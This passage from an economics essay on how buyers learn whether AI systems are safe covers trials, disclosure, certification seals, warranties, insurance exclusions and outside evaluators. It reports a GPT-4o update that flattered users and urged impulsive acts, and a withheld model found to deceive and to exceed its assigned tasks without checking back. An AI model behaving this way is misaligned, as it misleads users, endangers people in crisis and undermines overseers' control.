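OpenAI had already released a model with this kind of fault. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI wrote the following month that, besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour is a safety problem for someone in a mental health crisis.

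Before the full release, OpenAI let a small share of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because the other results looked good. It had also begun using ratings from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as an extra training signal. OpenAI said this probably weakened another signal that had limited sycophancy.

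Many users must have encountered the sycophancy during the test, unlike a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. They had no reason to report it, because a reply that agrees with you looks like a good reply, so a longer test with the same users would probably have produced more approval. The sycophancy was easier to recognise after the release, when people could see the absurd things the model had praised in other people's conversations.

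The episode shows that a company can ask for feedback from people who have tried a system, get a favourable answer and still miss a fault those people have seen. We can't conclude from it that users would have paid more for the faulty version.

### Informing buyers and reassuring them

A trial can therefore shrink the discount in two ways. It can inform buyers, so they pay more for safe systems and less for unsafe ones, or it can reassure them without informing them, so they pay more for both.

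In the example of systems worth 100 and 40, buyers pay 70 for either kind without a trial, so the discount on a safe system is 30. Suppose a trial correctly shows whether a system is safe three times in four. Buyers will pay 85 after a good result and 55 after a bad one, so a safe system will sell for 77.5 on average and an unsafe one for 62.5. The average discount on a safe system falls to 22.5, and a developer earns 15 more per sale by making its system safe.

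Now suppose that the trial reveals nothing about safety, but buyers enjoy it and will then pay 85 for either a safe or an unsafe system. The discount falls further, to 15. A seller whose safe system costs 80 to supply would have left the market at a price of 70, but can now stay. However, buyers overpay by 45 for every unsafe system, and a developer still earns nothing extra by making a system safe.

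The result could be even worse if buyers find unsafe systems more charming. If buyers would pay 80 for a safe system after a trial and 90 for an unsafe one, the discount on safe systems would still have fallen from 30 to 20, but developers would earn 10 less per sale for making a system safe.

Higher prices or greater trust after a trial are thus weak evidence that buyers have learned about safety. Zou found a gap between how much users and non-users trust an AI assistant, but it would appear whether use had informed people or merely made them comfortable. Sales can also rise without better information, as they did for the investment funds that Chinese companies promoted by livestream.

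Only the difference in price between safe and unsafe systems after a trial shows whether buyers can tell them apart. Comparing average prices before and after the trial helps a little. When buyers start with accurate beliefs about how common unsafe systems are, a trial that informs them only about safety shouldn't change the average price much, because higher prices for systems that seem safe offset lower prices for those that seem unsafe. In the first case above, the average of 77.5 and 62.5 is still 70. But real buyers may start out too pessimistic, and accurate information would then raise the average. They also learn how useful a system is, and buyers who dislike risk will pay somewhat more once they are less uncertain.

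### An experiment to separate the two

To measure that difference, researchers would need to randomise both an AI assistant's true safety and who gets to try it. They would need two versions of the same assistant that are equally useful and pleasant but differ in how often they do harm.

The harm has to matter to participants without being dangerous. One option is an assistant that earns money for its owner by completing 500 small tasks. The safe version makes no costly mistakes, while the unsafe version makes about one in 500 tasks, and each mistake takes $3 from the owner's earnings. Researchers would tell all participants these facts, and that half of the assistants are safe.

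One group of participants would bid for an assistant straight away, and another would first try theirs on 20 tasks of their choice. Each participant in these groups would get a safe or an unsafe assistant at random. Two more groups would know that their assistant was safe, and one of these would also get a trial. Researchers would need these two groups to calculate the discount.

Participants would bid under the same rule as in PRISM-X, but the researchers would carry out the sales, and buyers would pay the price and keep whatever the assistant earned. The table shows two possible sets of results, on the scale of the earlier example. In both, we suppose that people find the assistant slightly more useful than they expected, which adds 5 to every bid after a trial.

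| Average bid | If the trial informs | If the trial only reassures |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be safe, no trial | 100 | 100 |
| Known to be safe, after a trial | 105 | 105 |
| Safety hidden, no trial | 70 | 70 |
| Safe but hidden, after a trial | 82.5 | 90 |
| Unsafe but hidden, after a trial | 67.5 | 90 |
| Discount on a safe assistant after a trial | 22.5 | 15 |

If researchers tested only safe assistants, they would see the discount fall in both columns, and fall further in the second, where buyers had learned nothing. They would miss the difference in bids for unsafe assistants, which drop below 70 in the first column and rise to 90 in the second.

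In the version where an unsafe assistant makes one mistake in 500 tasks, people should learn very little about safety from a trial. A trial of 20 tasks has a 4 percent chance of exposing an unsafe assistant, and 20 tasks without a mistake raise the chance that an assistant is safe from 50 to 51 percent. If bids rise much more than they do in the groups that know their assistant is safe, the extra rise would have to come from reassurance.

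The researchers could run a second version in which the unsafe assistant makes a mistake once in 20 tasks and each mistake costs 12 cents. The owner would still lose $3 on average over 500 tasks, but a trial would expose the assistant 64 percent of the time. If people are responding to evidence, their bids for safe and unsafe assistants should diverge in this version but not in the other. If bids rise equally in both versions, they are responding to something other than evidence.

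The experiment could also make half of the assistants flatter their users and the other half speak plainly, with safe and unsafe assistants in each half. This would test directly whether people pay for sycophancy, which PRISM-X could not do. Participants could also estimate the chance that their assistant was safe and earn a bonus for accuracy. These estimates would show whether people who bid more for a flattering assistant simply like being flattered, or whether the flattery also made them think it was safer.

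Another group could watch a demonstration prepared by a seller who earns more when bids are higher. Comparing this group with people who chose their own tasks would show how much buyers take into account that the seller chose what to show.

Bids in PRISM-X varied from person to person with a standard deviation of about $2.50. With that much variation, researchers would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 40-cent difference between two groups. An experiment with all five groups in the table would need about 3,000 people, less than 1 percent of the number who took part in the software company's experiment on free trial length.

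## What else could convince a buyer that a system is safe?

Few buyers can run enough tasks to learn how often a system causes rare harm. The developer may know more, and would want to prove its system safe if it could. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, when buyers can easily check claims, this motive can be enough to reveal the truth about every seller's product, even if no law requires disclosure.

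### Why silence can give a seller away

Suppose AI systems come in four equally common grades of safety, worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to a buyer. Each developer can cheaply prove its own system's grade but can't fake a better one.

If nobody publishes proof, buyers pay the average, 70. The developer of the best system will therefore publish its proof and charge 100. Buyers now know that the other systems are worth 80, 60 or 40, so they pay the average, 60, for each, and the developer of the second-best system has a reason to publish too. The average of the last two is 50, so the developer whose system is worth 60 also publishes. Only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing, and buyers can work out from its silence that its system is worth 40. Economists call this process unravelling.

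Unravelling stops if proof is expensive. If proof cost 45 per sale, the best developer would keep only 55 after publishing, so it would stay silent and sell at 70 like everybody else.

Buyers also have to believe that a silent developer is hiding something. In the earlier example, half of all systems are safe and worth 100, and the rest are worth 40. If every safe developer could prove its system was safe, buyers would pay only 40 for a system without proof. But if only one safe developer in ten could prove it, nearly half of the systems without proof would be safe. Buyers would then pay about 68 for one, so an unsafe developer would lose almost nothing by staying silent.

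This is close to the real situation for rare harm. A developer with a safe system often can't prove that it's safe, so a developer that has an unsafe system, or has avoided looking for faults, can use this difficulty as an excuse for publishing nothing.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. Suppose an unsafe system has an even chance of passing any one safety test. If its developer runs ten different tests, the system will almost certainly pass at least one, and the developer can publish only that result. If buyers knew that there were ten tests, they would suspect that the system had failed the ones with missing results. This is a good argument for the standardised disclosures that *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) recommends. Even then, disclosure has limits, since accuracy scores in Erlei and colleagues' experiment helped people choose better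 systems but didn't make them use AI more.

A law can require developers to disclose safety information they wouldn't volunteer. Under the European Union's AI Act, sellers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to give the firms that use them information about tested accuracy and known dangers. In July 2026 The National Law Review reported, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until these duties apply, buyers of high-risk systems will depend more on what sellers choose to publish, and even afterwards the disclosures won't cover faults that developers haven't found.

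### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

With certification, buyers rely on a third party's check instead of the seller's word. Zhang, Li and Bao assumed in their model that certificates were truthful. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested two real seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors, one from TRUSTe and one from BBBOnLine.

Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, used the company's data to find out which sites deserved trust. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed programs from the sites on isolated virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. The comparison covered about half a million popular sites.

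| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Sites with the seal were also more likely to be untrustworthy when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

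A seal should raise a buyer's confidence only if good sellers are more likely to get it than bad ones. The figures in the table imply that an untrustworthy site was 2.2 times as likely to have TRUSTe's seal as a trustworthy one. If a certificate for AI systems had the same bias, a buyer who saw it should lower their estimate of the chance that the system is safe from 50 to 31 percent, and pay 59 instead of 70.

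TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, because it charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year. It relied mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices and revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a site to change anything. Its terms prohibited users from relying on its certificates.

The seal may have kept its value because people were slow to notice that less trustworthy sites were getting it. None of the 28 sites that had it in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of 1,554 sites in January 2006. Edelman suggests that the first members gave the seal a good reputation, which later helped worse sites. However, these figures rest on the assumption that each site had always behaved as it did at the time of the study.

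TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site had to change something first. This is compatible with Edelman's results, because a certifier can turn away 12 percent of applicants and still end up with worse sites than average if untrustworthy sites are especially keen to apply. TRUSTe's rules also covered less than visitors may have assumed, since a site could send hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. Buyers of AI systems could make the same mistake if they took a certificate for good record-keeping as evidence that a system rarely leaks data.

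BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its seal looks better, but it certified so few sites that a seal awarded at random would do as well about one time in 14. The detailed checks were also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman was writing, and it later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

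A certificate can convince buyers that a system is safe even if the test behind it is imperfect. Suppose a test passes every safe system and one in three unsafe ones. If certified systems sell for 100 and others for 40, an unsafe developer that applies has a one in three chance of gaining 60, or 20 on average. If applying costs the equivalent of 25 per sale, the unsafe developer won't apply, but a safe one will, because it gains 35 after the fee.

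A lenient test can be worse than no test. If nine unsafe systems in ten passed, safe and unsafe developers alike would apply, and buyers would pay only about 72 for a certified system. After paying the fee of 25, a safe developer would keep 47, compared with the 70 it would receive if nobody offered certificates.

### Labels that contain a promise

*Security Update Labels* (Morgner, Mai and colleagues, 2019) proposes a label for internet-connected devices that needs no certifier. The manufacturer would have to print the date until which it guarantees security updates, and how quickly it will fix a reported flaw. A manufacturer that guarantees nothing would have to say so on the label.

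The researchers asked more than 1,400 people to choose between imaginary products. For a type of device that people considered a high security risk, the length of the update guarantee accounted for 31 percent of the listed features' total influence on their choices, at least twice as much as any other feature. For a low-risk device, it accounted for 20 percent. People also preferred a manufacturer that would fix flaws within 10 days to one that would take 30.

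These results suggest that people understand such a label and care about it. They don't measure the discount, because nobody spent any money and the percentages depend on which features and prices the researchers included.

The label is credible because customers can often tell whether an update has arrived, and the proposal would require the manufacturer to compensate them if it hasn't. But the label doesn't describe how secure a device is when it leaves the factory. Morgner and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers might spend less on security before release, expecting to fix flaws later.

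AI developers could make similar promises, such as fixing reported dangers within 30 days or warning customers before changing a model. Customers could easily check whether they had been warned, but a repair would be harder to check, because a model that gave dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers would look much the same after an update whether or not the developer had fixed it.

### Evaluators who see more than customers do

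Outside evaluators can examine a developer's internal records and may learn about failures that no single customer would see. In one recent case, they examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Customers wouldn't learn from this how often a model does harm, but it illustrates how much outsiders can check.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The report treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning sign. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said it had not reached this threshold but was less confident of this than before.

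METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version of the report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

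METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public wording was technically defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but only someone with access to the private version could tell how close the company was to the threshold.

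METR also published its own assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though it got free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

This is a better arrangement than TRUSTe's, because METR didn't earn a fee for a favourable result. An evaluator that depends on a company for access may still hesitate to criticise it, but METR doesn't seem to have been very timid. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about the same kind of risk.

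Readers can check little of the new assessment themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but it admitted, in a passage quoted by Brinsa, that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

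Earlier terms gave the developer even more control. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report for METR. It allowed publication and redacted nothing.

A developer's power to veto the publication of a review matters because buyers can't tell how many reviews have been suppressed. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and reviewers approve 90 percent of safe systems and 30 percent of unsafe ones. If every developer gets one review and publishes it only if it is favourable, a system with a published review has a 75 percent chance of being safe. If developers can get three reviews without telling buyers and publish only the best one, that chance falls to 60 percent, assuming the reviewers err independently.

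### A promise to pay

A developer can also offer a warranty, a promise to pay for any harm its system does. Grossman's 1981 paper covers both warranties and disclosure. A warranty can be a signal, an action that informs buyers because it would cost a seller of unsafe systems more than a seller of safe ones.

Suppose each customer gives a system 10,000 tasks a year. An unsafe system fails once in 10,000 tasks, a safe one fails once in a million, and each failure costs the customer 60. If developers promise to pay 70 for every failure, customers will pay at least 100 for either kind of system, because they no longer lose money when it fails.

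| | Safe system | Unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of supplying it | 80 | 20 |
| Expected payouts per customer | 0.7 | 70 |
| Profit at a price of 100 with the promise | 19.3 | 10 |
| Profit at a price of 40 without the promise | loss of 40 | 20 |

The safe developer makes the promise and the unsafe one doesn't, so customers can tell them apart without testing anything.

The promise also gives developers a reason to make their systems safer. In the earlier example of hidden effort, a developer with 100 customers could make its system safe for a one-time cost of 3,000. Under this promise, that would save the developer about 6,900 in payouts.

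The warranty works only if customers can notice failures and prove what caused them. If they could do so for only one failure in ten, the warranty would cost the unsafe developer 7 instead of 70. The unsafe developer would then make a profit of 73 by offering the same warranty as the safe one, and buyers could no longer use the warranty to tell them apart. Raising the payout to 700 would restore the difference between the two developers, but it would also tempt customers to cause or fake failures.

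A limit on compensation weakens the signal too. If a failure could cost a customer a million dollars but the contract limits compensation to a year's subscription, an unsafe developer can afford to offer the contract. The customer would still bear most of the loss.

Tomei and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI providers had resorted to unlimited indemnities (promises to cover customers' legal losses) to keep up their sales. One would expect this from sellers whose customers worry about hidden risks. But the best-known indemnities, such as Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment of 2023, cover claims that AI output infringes copyright, so a customer can't infer from them that the system rarely leaks files.

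### Insurers who would rather not pay

Buyers can believe an insurer's opinion about a system's safety because the insurer loses money if that opinion is wrong. In the warranty example, insuring a customer against failures would cost about 60 a year for an unsafe system and 0.6 for a safe one. If insurers could tell the systems apart, buyers could judge a system's safety by its premium.

If insurers can't tell safe systems from unsafe ones, they face a lemons problem of their own. They would have to charge about 30 to insure either kind. Customers who knew their systems were safe wouldn't pay 30 for protection worth 0.6, so mostly customers with unsafe systems would buy insurance, and the premium would rise towards 60.

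Tomei and colleagues write that insurance worked better in commercial property. When insurers raised premiums for buildings at high risk from natural disasters, owners made improvements such as new roofs to get lower rates. An insurer can inspect a roof more easily than an AI model. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once.

In 2026 many insurers were trying to avoid AI risk. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI from their policies. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market with no clear standard, in which policies that didn't mention AI could lead to disputes over claims. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered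 for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional insurance, and that most of brokers' clients hadn't checked whether they were still covered.

People in the insurance business disagree with parts of this approach. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Erin Kenneally said in an interview that insurers were removing AI from policies faster than they were adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*). Kenneally's company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, so it would benefit if they stopped excluding AI.

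An exclusion isn't evidence that AI systems are unsafe, because insurers also avoid risks they can't measure. But it can increase buyers' discount. Suppose an unsafe system costs a firm 60, and the firm's insurance used to cover 40 of that. With the insurance, the firm would value an unsafe system at 80 instead of 40, and would discount a system of unknown safety by only 10. Without the insurance, the discount returns to 30. Firms that haven't noticed the exclusion will keep applying the smaller discount and pay too much.

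New companies hope to fill the gap. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Monitoring could give Harbor the information about failures that other insurers lack. But if Harbor covers only the agents it monitors, a firm would still have to choose an AI system before learning what Harbor had found.

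### Holding back a finished model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception, and that the model would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which customers might well have liked in a trial.

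The decision probably did OpenAI some harm. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came the day before an OpenAI developer event and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expects people to dismiss the announcement as a publicity stunt, but points out that investors seem to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

A costly action signals safety only if careless developers wouldn't find it worthwhile too. Suppose withholding a faulty model loses a developer 20 in sales. A careful developer expects the faults to cost it 30 after release, so it withholds the model. A careless one expects to escape most of the blame and lose only 10, so it releases the model. Buyers could then trust a developer that withholds a model. But if that trust brought in extra business worth 15, the careless developer would gain 25 by withholding the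 model, more than the 20 it lost in sales, so it would withhold the model too.

Buyers also learn from the announcement that OpenAI had built a model with these faults. Suppose one in ten of a careful developer's models is faulty and it withholds all of those, while half of a careless developer's models are faulty and it withholds a fifth of those. Each then withholds one model in ten, so buyers can't tell from a withheld model which kind of developer built it. If the careless developer withheld only one in fifty of its faulty models, seeing a model withheld would raise buyers' estimate of the chance that its developer is careful from 50 to 91 percent.

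We can't say which of these cases better describes OpenAI. The decision is some evidence that its safety tests can stop a release, even at an inconvenient time. It is much weaker evidence about the models OpenAI does sell. Jackson reports that the company planned to use the same base model for later versions, and buyers would need new evidence about whether those versions had the same faults.

OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its later proposal for rules that would apply to every leading developer, since a company that pauses alone can fall behind. If all of them had to wait, buyers could no longer identify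 the careful developers by their willingness to wait, though they would have less need to if the rules made every system safer.

### Which assurance suits which harm

Most of these assurances can inform buyers about harm that a trial would miss, but none covers everything. The table compares them with a trial of a few hundred tasks.

| What the buyer wants to know | Trial use | What could help instead |
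|---|---|---|
| How often it makes common mistakes | Good evidence, if the buyer can recognise them | Results from a standard set of tests |
| How often it does rare harm that the buyer would notice | Very little evidence | A warranty, or insurance priced by someone who can measure the risk |
| How often it does harm that leaves no visible sign | Almost no evidence | An evaluator with access to the developer's incident records |
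| What the developer does with customers' data | No evidence | A strict certifier that inspects the developer's systems |
| How it will behave after an update | Little evidence | A new evaluation, or a warranty that covers later versions |
| How careful the developer is in general | Little evidence | Costly acts, such as withholding a faulty model |
| How much harm it does to other people | Little evidence | Disclosure law, or an evaluator who looks for such harm |

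A large firm can negotiate a warranty and hire its own evaluator. A consumer with a $20 subscription can do neither, and has to rely on labels, certificates and whatever the law requires.

Informing buyers does little to reduce harm to other people, but making users liable for that harm could help. If the user in the earlier example had to compensate strangers for the full 60 of damage, they would refuse a system worth 40 to them even if it were free.
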